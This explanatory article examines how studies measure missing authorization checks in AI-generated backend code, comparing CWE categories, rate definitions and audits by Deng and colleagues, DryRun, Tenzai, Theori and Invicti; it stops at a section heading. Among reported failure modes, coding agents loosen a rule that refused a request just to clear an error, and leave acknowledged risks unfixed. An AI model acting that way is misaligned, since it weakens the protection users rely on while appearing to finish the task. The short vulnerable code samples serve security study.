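# Measuring how often AI-generated code lacks authorization checks

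## What an authorization check is and what a rate of missing checks measures

An authorization check is the part of a program that determines whether a user may take a particular action, such as reading an invoice or deleting a project. Authentication is a separate step that establishes who the user is, usually through a login. In a web application, both belong on the backend, the server program that holds the data and answers requests from browsers and phones. A backend that authenticates users but never checks what they may do gives any account holder access to every other user's data.

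AI tools now write backend code, sometimes producing a whole application from a plain-language description. Researchers and security companies have published different figures for how often that code lacks authorization checks. Some of the variation comes from differences in the code, but a good part comes from the measurement. A missing check is a flaw only if someone intended to restrict access, and the code alone does not always show that intent.

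Missing authorization checks are an old flaw and can do serious damage. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 incident at OpenReview, which many machine-learning conferences use for peer review. An authorization failure in OpenReview's API, the set of requests that its backend answers, exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions to one conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

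### The invoice API

Take a small billing service with two customers, Alice and Bob. Each has an account, and every invoice belongs to one account. The backend answers requests at endpoints, an endpoint being one method and path, and the endpoint `GET /invoices/{id}` returns the invoice whose number stands in the path. In Python, and close to an example that Duarte and colleagues use, it might look like this:

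```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(id):
    return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", id)
```

The line `@login_required` turns away anyone who has not logged in. That is authentication, and it works. The query on the last line then picks out the invoice by its number and by nothing else. If invoice 41 is Alice's, Bob can log in with his own password, request `/invoices/41` and read it. The repair is one more condition in the query:

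```python
    return db.one("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND account_id = ?",
                  id, current_user.account_id)
```

Now Bob's request matches no row, and he gets nothing. Alice notices no difference.

The check could also be somewhere else. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists five forms that it takes in real applications: a comparison of the record's owner with the caller, a query limited to the caller's records (as above), a call to a permission function, a test that ties the record to a parent object the application has already checked, and a requirement that the caller hold some role. Any of these may be in a different file from the endpoint, in code that runs before it or in a function several calls further down. So "this endpoint has no check" is a claim about the whole application, and a reader who has seen only the four lines above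 cannot be sure of it.

### Names for the flaw

Most studies label what they find using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Three of its entries are relevant to missing authorization checks.

MITRE's *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization", covers a product that performs no authorization check when someone tries to reach a resource or carry out an action. *CWE-863*, "Incorrect Authorization", covers a product that performs the check incorrectly. MITRE's example is a medical records program that reads the user's role from a cookie. The user controls the cookie, so anyone can set the role to "Reader" and open a patient's history. *CWE-639*, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", covers the case in which one user reaches another's record by changing the value that identifies it, for example by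 changing 42 to 41 in the path of the invoice API.

MITRE illustrates CWE-639 with an invoice query that helps explain why ordinary use may not reveal the flaw. The web page in the example lists only the user's own invoices, so the application looks correct until a caller bypasses the page and sends a request directly.

The CWE entries for absent and wrong authorization checks overlap, even though the two are clearly different in principle. MITRE files CWE-639 as a child of CWE-863, the entry for wrong checks, yet the invoice query that illustrates CWE-639 contains no authorization check. A bulletin board example under CWE-862, the entry for absent checks, has the same flaw. It verifies the login and then displays any private message by its number. Duarte and colleagues mix the two categories in a single figure. They title their invoice example "authorization incorrectly enforced", but the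 note beneath the code reads "Required check absent".

MITRE advises anyone classifying a vulnerability to look for a more specific entry before choosing CWE-862 or CWE-863. CWE-639 is more specific, so an analyst who follows that advice will file the invoice flaw there. A study that counts only CWE-862 will then miss the flaw, although most people would call it a missing check.

The CWE-639 pattern is also called insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization (BOLA). Yang and colleagues treat these names as synonyms, as many practitioners do. MITRE, however, notes that IDOR, as the security organisation OWASP once described it, also included attacks on file paths, and it suspects that BOLA is the broader of the two terms. MITRE also discourages the abbreviation "auth" because it can mean authentication or authorization. A figure for "missing auth" may therefore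 refer to endpoints that require no login, which is a different flaw with its own CWE entry.

CWE-862, CWE-863 and CWE-639 all belong to a much broader category, "Broken Access Control". OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, puts this category first (A01) in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks to web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists forty weaknesses in the category, including path traversal (tricking a server into opening files outside the intended folder), cross-site request forgery (making a victim's browser send an unintended request) and secrets left in source code comments. An application can therefore have broken access control in OWASP's sense even if every endpoint checks its callers correctly.

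MITRE also ranks weaknesses. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition, missing authorization stands 4th, up from 9th the year before. Incorrect authorization is 17th, up from 18th, and CWE-639 is 24th, up from 30th. Authors sometimes cite these ranks as evidence that developers often forget the check, and the ranks support that only loosely. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the ranking rests on 39,080 public vulnerability records from the twelve months to June 2025. MITRE counted the records that each weakness caused, rescaled the count to run from 0 to 1, did the same with the average severity, and multiplied:

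score = frequency × severity × 100

A 4th place means that people found and published many such flaws, and that the flaws were fairly severe. Because that formula doesn't count the endpoints that had their checks, the rank doesn't measure how often a programmer, human or AI, leaves a check out.

Comparisons between years also need some caution, because in 2025 MITRE stopped counting many narrow weaknesses under broader ones. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that CWE-269, a broad entry for privilege management, had 219 records under the new rule and would have had 633 if MITRE had included all its narrower relatives.

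### The access policy

Whether the first version of the invoice query is a flaw depends on who is supposed to see invoices. That rule is the access policy, whether or not anybody ever wrote it down. Duarte and colleagues express it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on resource r. For the billing service the policy is:

permitted(u, r) is true exactly when invoice r belongs to u's account.

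The running code draws a line of its own, between the requests that it answers and those that it refuses. An authorization flaw is a pair (u, r) for which the server answers although permitted(u, r) is false. Bob and invoice 41 are such a pair under the first query. Under the second there are none. (The opposite error, in which the server refuses somebody who is entitled to the record, is a bug as well, but it leaks nothing and the user tends to complain.)

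Suppose the same code runs at a housing cooperative whose members have agreed that everyone may see every bill. Then permitted(u, r) is true for every member and every invoice, so no pair violates it and the first query is correct. The "repaired" query would be wrong there because it hides bills that members are entitled to see. Duarte and colleagues likewise note that the code in their own example would be correct, unchanged, in an application where invoices are shared documents.

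The policy can also change without any change to the code. MITRE notes that authorization weaknesses may arise when someone moves a single-user application to a multi-user setting. If Alice builds the billing service for herself, the first query harms nobody, but it becomes a flaw once Bob opens an account.

The relation permitted(u, r) does not include the action, though most policies do. The cooperative might let every member read every bill but let only the billed household delete it, so it needs one relation for reading and another for deleting. Yang and colleagues handle this by ranking authority, from lowest to highest, as none, read, write and full, and requiring a higher level to change or delete a record than to read it.

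They also define an adequate check. It must use the authenticated caller's identity, not a user number that the client put in the request. It must apply to the record that the request actually touches. It must end the request when it fails, and it must be strong enough for the operation. All this must happen before the access takes effect, on every path through the code. One check they found, in an open-source business-intelligence platform, fails the second condition. Before deleting an access token, the code uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete it, and refuses if not. But the code builds the description of the token from the caller's own identity, so the check always passes. In the invoice API, the equivalent would be checking whether Bob may delete his own invoice and then deleting Alice's.

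### What goes into a rate

A published rate of missing checks depends on three things: what was counted as a flaw, what the count was divided by, and who or what detected the flaws. The invoice API, with a few more endpoints, can show how each one affects the result.

| Endpoint | What it does | Check under the billing service's policy | Check in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /login` | logs a user in | none needed | none |
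| `GET /plans` | shows the price list | none needed | none |
| `GET /invoices` | lists invoices | caller's account only | present |
| `GET /invoices/{id}` | returns one invoice | caller's account only | **absent** |
| `PUT /invoices/{id}` | changes an invoice | caller's account only | present |
| `DELETE /invoices/{id}` | deletes an invoice | caller's account only | present |

The omission rate is the share of places that lack a check among those where the policy requires one. Here the policy requires four checks and one is absent, so the rate is 25%. Dividing by all six endpoints would give 17%, and the choice of unit matters more in bigger applications. A crude tool that flags every endpoint without a check would flag three of the six, including the login page and the price list, which don't need one, and its user might report 50%. The same code has an omission rate of zero at the housing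 cooperative, where all members may read everything, because only the endpoints that change and delete invoices need a check and both have one.

The rate can also depend on what counts as a flaw. If the check on `DELETE` compared the wrong account, counting only absent checks would still give one in four, but counting wrong checks too would give two in four.

Prevalence is the share of applications with at least one such flaw. If ten developers each ask an AI tool for this billing service and four of the results have a missing check, the prevalence is 40%, whether each of the four lacks one check or all of them. OWASP's headline number resembles a prevalence. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* reports that 3.73% of the applications tested had broken access control. However, the flaw may be any of the forty weaknesses in that category, the divisor is a pool of tested applications, and because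 OWASP worked from donated data, the donors presumably used their own detection methods. Comparing 3.73% with an omission rate of 25% therefore wouldn't support any conclusion about AI.

The third measure, share of findings, is the fraction of all flaws found in a review that are authorization flaws. If a reviewer finds eight flaws in the billing service and one is the missing invoice check, the share is 12.5%. If the developer then fixes the other seven, the share rises to 100%, though Bob can read Alice's invoice as before. A share of findings is useful for deciding what to work on next, but it doesn't measure how often checks are missing. MITRE's ranking has the same limit, and it also factors in severity.

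Static scanners, which look for flaws in source code without running it, detect few missing authorization checks because no general rule specifies, for example, who owns an invoice. Duarte and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 30 known access-control flaws, and individual detectors found between 0 and 19 of them. MITRE warns that an automated search for absent checks may also raise false alarms, because some functions are open to every user by design. A published rate can therefore be too low because the tool missed flaws, or too high because it flagged functions that the policy leaves open.

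There are three competing views of the evidence on AI-written backends. The first is that authorization checks are often missing from applications that people build with AI. The second is that current models usually include the checks, at least when the application is small. The third is that a published rate is weak evidence for either of these views unless its publisher also states the access policy it was measured against.

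## The view that missing authorization is widespread in AI-built applications

People who think missing authorization is widespread mostly have vibe-coded applications in mind, which an AI agent writes almost entirely from natural-language requests. The person making the requests may have no programming experience and may never look at the code. An ownership check adds nothing this person can see, so a customer's invoice page looks finished even if the application never checks that the invoice belongs to that customer.

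Coding agents could often omit authorization checks even if they handle other parts of security well. Researchers at Tenzai, an AI security startup that compared five coding tools, think agents do well where a protection comes built in. Their abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives the example of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into an input field. Database libraries offer a standard way to keep input and commands separate, and the agents used it consistently. Authorization has no such standard protection, because a library doesn't contain information about which user owns which invoice.

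If this view is right, missing checks should be common in applications already online, and they should appear no matter which agent wrote the code. Researchers have looked for both patterns.

### An audit of 200 deployed applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 applications that were live on the public internet. They searched GitHub for code repositories containing traces of two popular AI tools. Claude Code, a command-line agent, leaves a configuration folder, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from prompts, leaves its name in the page's metadata. The search returned 74,800 repositories, of which 38,078 remained after they removed trivial, oversized and undocumented projects. They then kept only those where an AI had written the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both the commits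 and the lines of code.

That left 9,041 repositories. Of these, 8,695 held web applications, of which 984 had a working public deployment. The 200 applications are a random sample of those 984.

The researchers then audited every application four times. They used two AI agents, GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), and ran both with two different sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them describing the same flaw in different words. The researchers merged the duplicates and removed flaws that an AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent checked each candidate by reading the code, tracing whether a user's input could reach the flaw, looking for guards along the way and trying a harmless probe against the live site. It kept 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each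 of those, leaving 1,186 vulnerabilities.

Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and the reviewers rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Broken access control, a broad OWASP category, accounted for 339 vulnerabilities, or 28.6% of the total. These appeared in 128 applications (64%), and 261 of them were in backend code. One affected application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information.

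The 28.6% is a share of findings and the 64% is a prevalence. Neither is an omission rate, because nobody counted the places where a check was needed. A low omission rate can produce a high prevalence. Suppose an application needs twenty checks, and an agent omits each one, independently, 5% of the time. The chance that all twenty are present is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of such applications would lack at least one check, which matches the figure that Deng and colleagues report. Real omissions probably cluster, so the true omission rate behind that figure could be quite different.

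An earlier version of the paper, which also audited 200 applications but drew them from a somewhat larger corpus, gives some idea of how much the method matters.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories in the corpus | 10,517 | 9,041 |
| Candidates after merging duplicates | 1,934 | 2,125 |
| Left after the validation agent | 1,513 | 1,287 |
| Left after human review | 1,471 | 1,186 |
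| Applications with any vulnerability | 90% | 91% |
| Broken access control, share of findings | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Broken access control, share of applications | 75.5% | 64% |

The share of applications with broken access control fell by about eleven points between two rounds of nearly the same study, but it remained a clear majority. The share with at least one vulnerability hardly changed. In the earlier version, the validation agent passed on candidates that looked plausible or uncertain, while in the current one it passes on those it has confirmed. This stricter filter may not explain the whole drop, because the corpus changed too.

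The earlier version also compared its 75.5% with the 3.74% OWASP reported for applications in OWASP's own data, and took the difference as a sign that agents overlook checks that human developers usually write. The current version more soundly advises against comparing the two rates directly.

The 64% may include weaknesses other than missing authorization in the narrow sense, because only a few of the forty weaknesses in OWASP's category concern an absent or incorrect check. Deng and colleagues sorted their findings by OWASP category, so their counts give an upper limit for the three CWE classes (862, 863 and 639) but not their actual number. In the earlier version, they attributed the category to "missing or incomplete authorization checks", which suggests that the actual number is not far below that limit.

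The sample is also skewed, because it contains open-source projects built with two tools, and companies that run vibe-coded applications for paying customers usually keep the code private. The 90% rule probably matters more. An owner who added the missing checks by hand could push the human share of the code above 10%, and the application would then leave the sample. So the 64% describes applications that had little human editing. That is a fair definition of vibe coding, but the figure is weak evidence about teams of developers who use an AI assistant and review what it writes. Within these limits, the result doesn't depend on one tool. When the researchers separated the Claude Code repositories from the Lovable ones, vulnerabilities were about equally prevalent in both, and the ranking of OWASP categories was similar (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order).

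Another limitation is that Claude Code looked for flaws in applications it had written itself, and a model may miss in review what it missed when writing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and the second auditing agent partly addresses it. The human reviewers could remove false alarms, but they saw only what the validation agent passed on, so they could not recover a real flaw that it had rejected.

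The researchers tested for missed flaws in two ways. One was a blind check of 20 repositories, from which they put the miss rate below 15%. They used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for estimating the rate of something that never happens in n trials. Its true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, and 3/20 is 15%. The bound is loose because the check was small. It limits the share of repositories with a missed flaw, but doesn't directly limit the share of flaws missed. It also assumes that the checkers would have seen what the agents didn't.

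In the other test, the audit found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop that OWASP publishes for training. That figure probably overstates how well the audit detects flaws, because people have published write-ups of Juice Shop's flaws for years and the models were very likely trained on them. Any flaws the audit missed would make the 64% too low.

The live probes raise a different problem. A probe can show that the server answers a request, but not whether it should have refused, which is the disputed question in authorization. A healthcare provider clearly should restrict access to a patient's records, but people might disagree about whether a hobby site should restrict access to its member list.

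### Why agents leave the check out

Those who hold this view need to explain why the vulnerabilities occur, because a count alone wouldn't persuade anyone that the problem will last when next year's models might do better. For each vulnerability, Deng and colleagues read the code, the comments and the commits that had produced it, and labelled how it came about. Two of them did this separately and then merged their labels into eight "failure modes".

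The largest category, called hidden security rules, has 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5% of the total. A hidden rule is something safe code has to do even though the user never asked for it, such as scrambling passwords before storing them or checking permissions on the server instead of in the browser. The visible features usually still work when such a check is missing, so neither the agent nor the user has a failure to investigate.

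The 55.5% covers vulnerabilities of every type, and the paper's example is unrelated to authorization (the code writes an outside server's response into a web page without making it safe to display). The failure mode appears most in access control and injection, but its label is also very broad. Hardly anyone who asks for an invoice page adds that other customers mustn't see the invoices, so nearly every omitted ownership check will qualify unless its history shows something more specific.

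Deng and colleagues classify hidden rules as "knowledge defects". The commits can't really show that the agent lacked knowledge, because an agent that knows a rule but ignores it writes the same code as one that doesn't know it. When the researchers replayed some of these tasks, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk in about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw.

A smaller failure mode, with 110 vulnerabilities (9.3%), is more specific to the way that agents build software in steps. The researchers call it incomplete change propagation: an agent adds a protection in one place and doesn't carry it over to the others. Their example comes from an application called FrameOps and involves middleware, which is code that a web framework runs before an endpoint's own code. Middleware is a popular place for checks because one line can cover many endpoints. An agent wrote a function, `validateApiKey`,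 that turns away callers without an API key, and attached it to a new group of endpoints. Shortened, the result looks like this:

```javascript
// new endpoints: the caller needs a key
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)

// older endpoints: anyone can call them
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)
```

Eleven older endpoints stayed open this way. Each line is fine on its own, and someone who looked only at the latest change would see a security improvement.

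The reverse can also happen. Suppose every endpoint in the billing service compares accounts properly, and Alice then asks for a download button. The agent adds `GET /invoices/{id}/pdf`, which fetches the invoice by number without comparing accounts. Deng and colleagues count both cases as the same failure. Omissions like the one in the PDF endpoint are among the easiest to defend as real flaws, because the rest of the application shows what the rule was.

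The FrameOps example is a slightly awkward fit for a count of missing authorization, though. Checking whether the caller has a key, and then treating all key holders alike, is closer to authentication, but Deng and colleagues call it an authorization check. Some of their 339 findings may likewise involve a missing login or key check rather than one user reaching another's data.

DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, found the same pattern when it had three coding agents build a racing game. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, all three wrote correct authentication middleware for the game's ordinary endpoints. The game also used WebSockets, connections that stay open so the server and browser can exchange messages, and none of the finished versions applied the middleware to them. The agents evidently could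 write the check, so inability is unlikely to explain the gap in this case.

Three of the other failure modes can also remove an authorization check. With forgotten obligations, the agent writes temporary code and never returns to it. An application called BoxCostPro went online with sign-in code that logged users in by email address alone, with a comment to add the password check later. This is an authentication flaw, but it also defeats authorization, because Bob can type Alice's address and then pass every ownership check as Alice. With demo-oriented design, placeholder permission logic stays in because the application looks right in a demo. With function-fix side effects, someone reports that a request fails, and the agent removes the error by loosening the rule that refused the request.

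Each of these labels is a cause that two people inferred from a commit history, which records only what changed and in what order. The inference is fairly safe where the code contains a note that the check is still to be added, but much weaker for the 658 hidden rules, where the evidence is mostly that something is missing.

### Applications that agents built for a test

Auditors of applications found on GitHub cannot tell exactly what instructions the owners gave the AI. DryRun and Tenzai avoided this problem by giving the instructions themselves.

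DryRun's test, published in March 2026, used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built two applications: the racing game and a web application for families to track their children's allergies and contacts. The specifications were realistic and contained no security guidance. The agents submitted their work in 30 pull requests, which are batches of changes that a colleague would normally review before they become part of the product. DryRun's own review agent scanned all of them. Help Net Security reports that 26 of the pull requests (87%) contained at least one vulnerability and that the scans found 143 issues.

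Those two totals are widely cited, but they cover security issues in general, not just authorization. They include weak secrets for signing login tokens, missing limits on repeated requests, and game scores that the server accepted without checking them. The final scans of the six completed codebases found 53 issues in total, rather than 143. The allergy application already had nine issues before the agents started, and Codex finished it with eight.

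Broken access control was the most widespread type of flaw DryRun found, appearing for all three agents in both applications. Most cases were endpoints that delete things or handle sensitive data without requiring a login. Strictly speaking, that is missing authentication, and a study that looked only for one user reaching another's records would miss it. But an endpoint that doesn't identify the caller can't apply an access policy either, and few owners intend to let strangers delete their data. Claude's version of the game also had an insecure direct object reference, the kind of flaw that lets one user reach another's records. It was introduced in the second pull request and was still there at the end, as was an open destructive endpoint from the first.

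Each agent built each application only once, which is too few runs to rank the agents, but press accounts have ranked them. The headline of TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), a repost of the company's announcement, says Claude left the most unresolved flaws, while Help Net Security reports that Gemini had the most high-severity findings in the game. The models are also a little old, since Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 models available for their replay a few months later.

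Tenzai compared more tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Each built the same three web applications from identical prompts, producing 15 codebases in total. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities, while the researchers' abstract for AppSec Day Israel reports 70. The method was better than DryRun's in one respect, because people verified every finding from three static scanners, Tenzai's hacking agent and Claude Code.

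The total of 69 vulnerabilities in 15 applications again mixes different kinds of flaws. Four of the five agents let customers order a negative number of items. Tenzai also deliberately included a feature in one application that is easy to build in a way that lets outsiders send requests through the server, and all five agents made that mistake. The total therefore doesn't show how often vulnerabilities would occur in ordinary use. The researchers told SecurityWeek that improper authorization checks on API access were among the most common issues they found.

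One of Tenzai's examples has circulated in some detail. In an online shop, Claude wrote the endpoint that deletes a product, and 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the code. The original is in PHP. In Python it would be roughly this:

```python
if user:
    if user.role != "admin" and product.seller_id != user.id:
        return forbidden()
delete(product)
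```

An administrator may delete any product, and a seller may delete only their own. The code enforces this rule for logged-in users. When a visitor hasn't logged in, `user` is empty, so the program skips the whole block containing the check and deletes the product. Testing the shop with two seller accounts would not reveal the flaw. The check fails the last of Yang and colleagues' conditions for an adequate check, which is that it must hold on every path through the code. The flaw could reasonably be classified as either a missing check or an incorrect one.

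Tenzai's researchers had hoped to find out which tool was safest, but one of them, Ori David, told Holmes and McLaughlin, "We don't really have a winner" (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*). 21CTO reports that every tool produced a similar number of bugs, although only Claude, Devin and Codex produced severe ones. With three applications per tool, that difference could easily be due to chance. Similar numbers of bugs are what we would expect if the cause is what users leave unsaid, as this view holds.

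DryRun sells a product that reviews code, and Tenzai sells one that attacks running applications. Each company used its own product in its test, and each gains customers if AI-written code looks dangerous. This is a reason to be wary of their totals, which depend on what each company counts as an issue. It is less of a reason to doubt an example like the deletion endpoint, where a programmer can read the code and see the flaw.

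Tenzai, DryRun, and Deng and colleagues all found poor access control, and their agreement is more convincing because the investigations differ on other flaws. Tenzai's researchers found no exploitable SQL injection in 15 test applications, and no cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run a hostile script. Deng and colleagues list injection, which covers both flaws, among the three biggest problems in the 200 real projects they studied. This may be because real projects grow larger and messier than test applications, or because older models built them.

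Tenzai's prompts contained no security advice, but they did spell out the application's requirements, which the researchers say included clear and detailed guidance on authorization. Violations of those rules are the best evidence here that agents sometimes omit authorization checks even when the owner has stated a policy. In the same passage of their abstract for AppSec Day Israel, the researchers concede that the agents handled basic authorization requirements "reasonably well" and that serious problems began as the rules became more complex.

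## The view that current models mostly get authorization right in small applications

Some security researchers think the alarm about AI-written backends is partly out of date. In their experience, current models write the ordinary ownership check, such as the one on Alice's invoices, even when nobody asks for it. The researchers accept that these applications still contain plenty of flaws, but they think most are of other kinds or occur in large applications, where the rules about who may do what are harder to follow.

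The evidence comes mainly from Theori and Invicti, two companies that sell security scanners. Alarming results would bring both companies more customers, which is a reason to take their favorable findings seriously.

### Theori's 28 applications

Theori, which sells its scanner under the name Xint, had five models build 27 small applications from scratch for Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex 5.3.

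The 27 applications are versions of just two products. One is a URL shortener, a service that turns long web addresses into short ones, which the Anthropic models built from a careful specification. The other is a message board, for which Theori imitated a casual user and asked for "a simple board" with no security guidance.

The 28th application is much larger. It is a content-management system (CMS), software for running a website, descended from Gnuboard, a widely used message board written in PHP. An AI rewrote it with newer frameworks, under instructions to make it more secure. People wrote all of the original code, according to Xint's announcement of the study, *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026).

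The scanner went over each application once, in about half an hour, and produced 8,827 detections. Removing duplicates left 513, and further checking confirmed 434 flaws, 196 in the small builds and 238 in the CMS.

Xint gives conflicting accounts of that last round. It says on its download page that every finding was "proven exploitable", and in the report that working demonstrations of the attacks confirmed the 434. But in the report's caveats, it says that the findings are "not exploit-proven" and that nobody ran them as live attacks. It also says there that about 4% of findings were removed in each group, but the published counts imply 25% for the small builds (260 down to 196) and 6% for the CMS (253 down to 238). It is safest to treat the 434 as flaws that survived a second look at the code.

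In the 27 small builds, Theori's researchers found three injection flaws and 22 flaws in a category they call authorization/IDOR. They had expected the applications to be "riddled with" injection flaws and IDORs. Only two of the 22 were critical. The small builds had 23 critical flaws in total, and nearly half were exposed secrets, such as a default signing key. Xint reports that the models "consistently added the right" ownership checks in straightforward cases, and it credits the AI companies with a genuine improvement.

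That conclusion is easy to miss in the press coverage. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports it near the end, but the headline is based on the total of 434, which covers every kind of flaw. The most common kind was resource exhaustion, which is unrelated to permissions. In this type of attack, an attacker overloads a server that doesn't limit requests or the amount of data it returns.

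### Why a larger application might be harder

Authorization/IDOR flaws made up 11% of the findings in the small builds (22 of 196) and 28% in the CMS (66 of 238). Theori's explanation is that an ownership check is local and easy, but a rule in a big application may span hundreds of endpoints and depend on the caller's identity and the record's state, "so a few sites always slip through".

Xint's example is a user who manages board X but not board Y, and who can edit board Y anyway. In Python, the difference between this rule and an ownership rule might look like this:

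```python
# own posts: the post itself names its author
allowed = post.author_id == user.id

# managed boards, wrong: true for a manager of any board
allowed = user.is_manager

# managed boards, right: asks who manages this post's board
allowed = user.id in post.board.manager_ids
```

The wrong version blocks ordinary users and lets managers work on their own boards, so it passes the two tests a developer is most likely to try. To write the right version, the programmer has to know that managers belong to particular boards, and that fact may be recorded far from the code for editing a post. The same check is also needed wherever someone can move, delete or export a post.

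Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, makes a similar point about flaws in general in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He thinks models do well on familiar flaws partly because these take little context to spot and fix, but still struggle with flaws that require "system-level understanding". His own example is resource exhaustion, because a model can't tell from the code how many requests a service should expect. Knowing who manages which board is similar.

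Strictly, the board example shows incorrect authorization rather than missing authorization. Xint counts missing and incorrect checks together, so the 66 flaws in the CMS are not all missing checks.

### Whether failures grow with size

The comparison between 11% and 28% is weaker than it looks because both numbers are shares of findings, and the other flaws differed a lot between the two groups.

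| Confirmed flaws | 27 small builds | Rewritten CMS |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 196 | 238 |
| Authorization/IDOR | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Injection | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| Authorization/IDOR, leaving out resource exhaustion | 18% | 31% |

Resource exhaustion is so common in the small builds that it lowers every other category's share there. Without it, the authorization/IDOR share rises from 18% to 31%, so the CMS share is about 1.7 times the small-build share instead of 2.5 times.

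The small builds averaged 0.8 authorization flaws each, and the CMS had 66. Theori could answer that these raw counts show the effect without any shares. That is fair if the claim is only that a larger application will contain more such flaws, which would be true even if a model omitted checks at the same rate in applications of every size, because a larger application needs more checks.

Xint also makes the more interesting claim that the omission rate itself goes up, saying that "at some point of complexity" the AI stopped checking access to individual objects. Testing this requires knowing how many places needed a check, which Xint doesn't report for any application. If each small build had eight such places, 216 in all, and each flaw was one bad check, the failure rate was about 10%. Under the same assumption about flaws, a CMS with 650 places would have the same failure rate, and one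 with 300 would have a rate of 22%. The published figures are consistent with either count.

The injection figures also don't fit Theori's explanation well. If models avoid injection because it takes little context to spot, as Wesie argues, a bigger codebase shouldn't make it much harder to avoid. Yet injection's share rose from 2% to 17%, a steeper rise than for authorization. The CMS must therefore differ from the small builds in something besides far-reaching rules. It may have more features to attack, as Xint suggests, or some flaws may have come from the old code. It is hard to judge how many flaws there were to inherit, because Xint describes the starting point in one place as Gnuboard5, a legacy system, and in another as Gnuboard7, a mature product whose old bugs were mostly gone.

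The CMS is also only one application, and it differs from the small builds in origin, instructions, programming frameworks and how complex its permissions are, as well as in size. Theori's researchers acknowledge much of this, calling the CMS "a real-world contrast, not a population rate" and labeling each of their explanations a hypothesis.

Of these differences, the complexity of the permissions may matter more than the number of lines. Tenzai also blames complex rules in its abstract for AppSec Day Israel, and its test applications were small. A small application with difficult rules could therefore have worse authorization than a large one in which every user sees only their own records. An effect of size is plausible, but Theori's data can't separate it from the effects of the other differences.

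### Invicti's 20,656 applications

Theori's small builds cover only two products. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) covers a far wider range, though with somewhat older models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bogdan Calin, a researcher at Invicti, generated 20,656 applications in about two days. He had several models list themes, technologies and requirements, then randomly combined items from the lists into prompts for a "production-ready" application. A prompt might ask for a restaurant's ordering site or an expense tracker with a particular database. He sent the prompts to the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and saved the returned files unchanged. In most vibe coding, an agent also runs the code, tests it and adds features later, but no agent did so here.

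Calin scanned all the applications with several static scanners, which produced thousands of alerts. In Invicti's *20,000 Apps Under the Sea*, a podcast about the study, he estimates that perhaps 20 of the alerts were real, although he checked only some of them by hand. He also read a few dozen of the applications in full, roughly one in 500. He concluded that modern models write much safer code than early coding assistants did, and he found far fewer cases of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal than he had expected.

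Missing authorization is not on that list, and Invicti gives no figure for it. The closest evidence is some code from RestoOrder Pro, an ordering site that GPT-5 wrote. The endpoint that changes an order's status uses `requireRole('admin')`, which blocks anyone who isn't an administrator. The model could therefore write a role check, but it may have been following an instruction, because some of Calin's prompts explicitly asked for role-based access control and the description of RestoOrder Pro lists it among the technologies. The role check also doesn't show whether one customer can read another's order by changing the order number in the request, and Calin doesn't say whether he tried this.

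RestoOrder Pro also shows how a correct check can fail to protect anything. After a login, the site gives the user a token that states their role, signed with a secret key to prevent tampering. GPT-5 had set the key to `supersecretjwt`, the one it used most often across Calin's applications. Calin changed the role in a customer's token to "admin", signed the token again with the known key and opened the administrator's dashboard. A count of missing authorization checks would not include this endpoint, since the check is present and works as written.

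Weak secrets of this kind were the main pattern Calin found. The phrase `supersecretkey` alone appeared in 1,182 applications, about 6% of the total. In the podcast, he says he saw no mistake in the code itself that recurred across models. This gives the view some support, because he would probably have noticed if missing ownership checks had been common in the applications he read. But it is an inference from what one reader of a few dozen applications didn't mention. The full set of 20,656 applications adds almost nothing to it, because only static scanners covered the rest.

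### What "fewer than expected" amounts to

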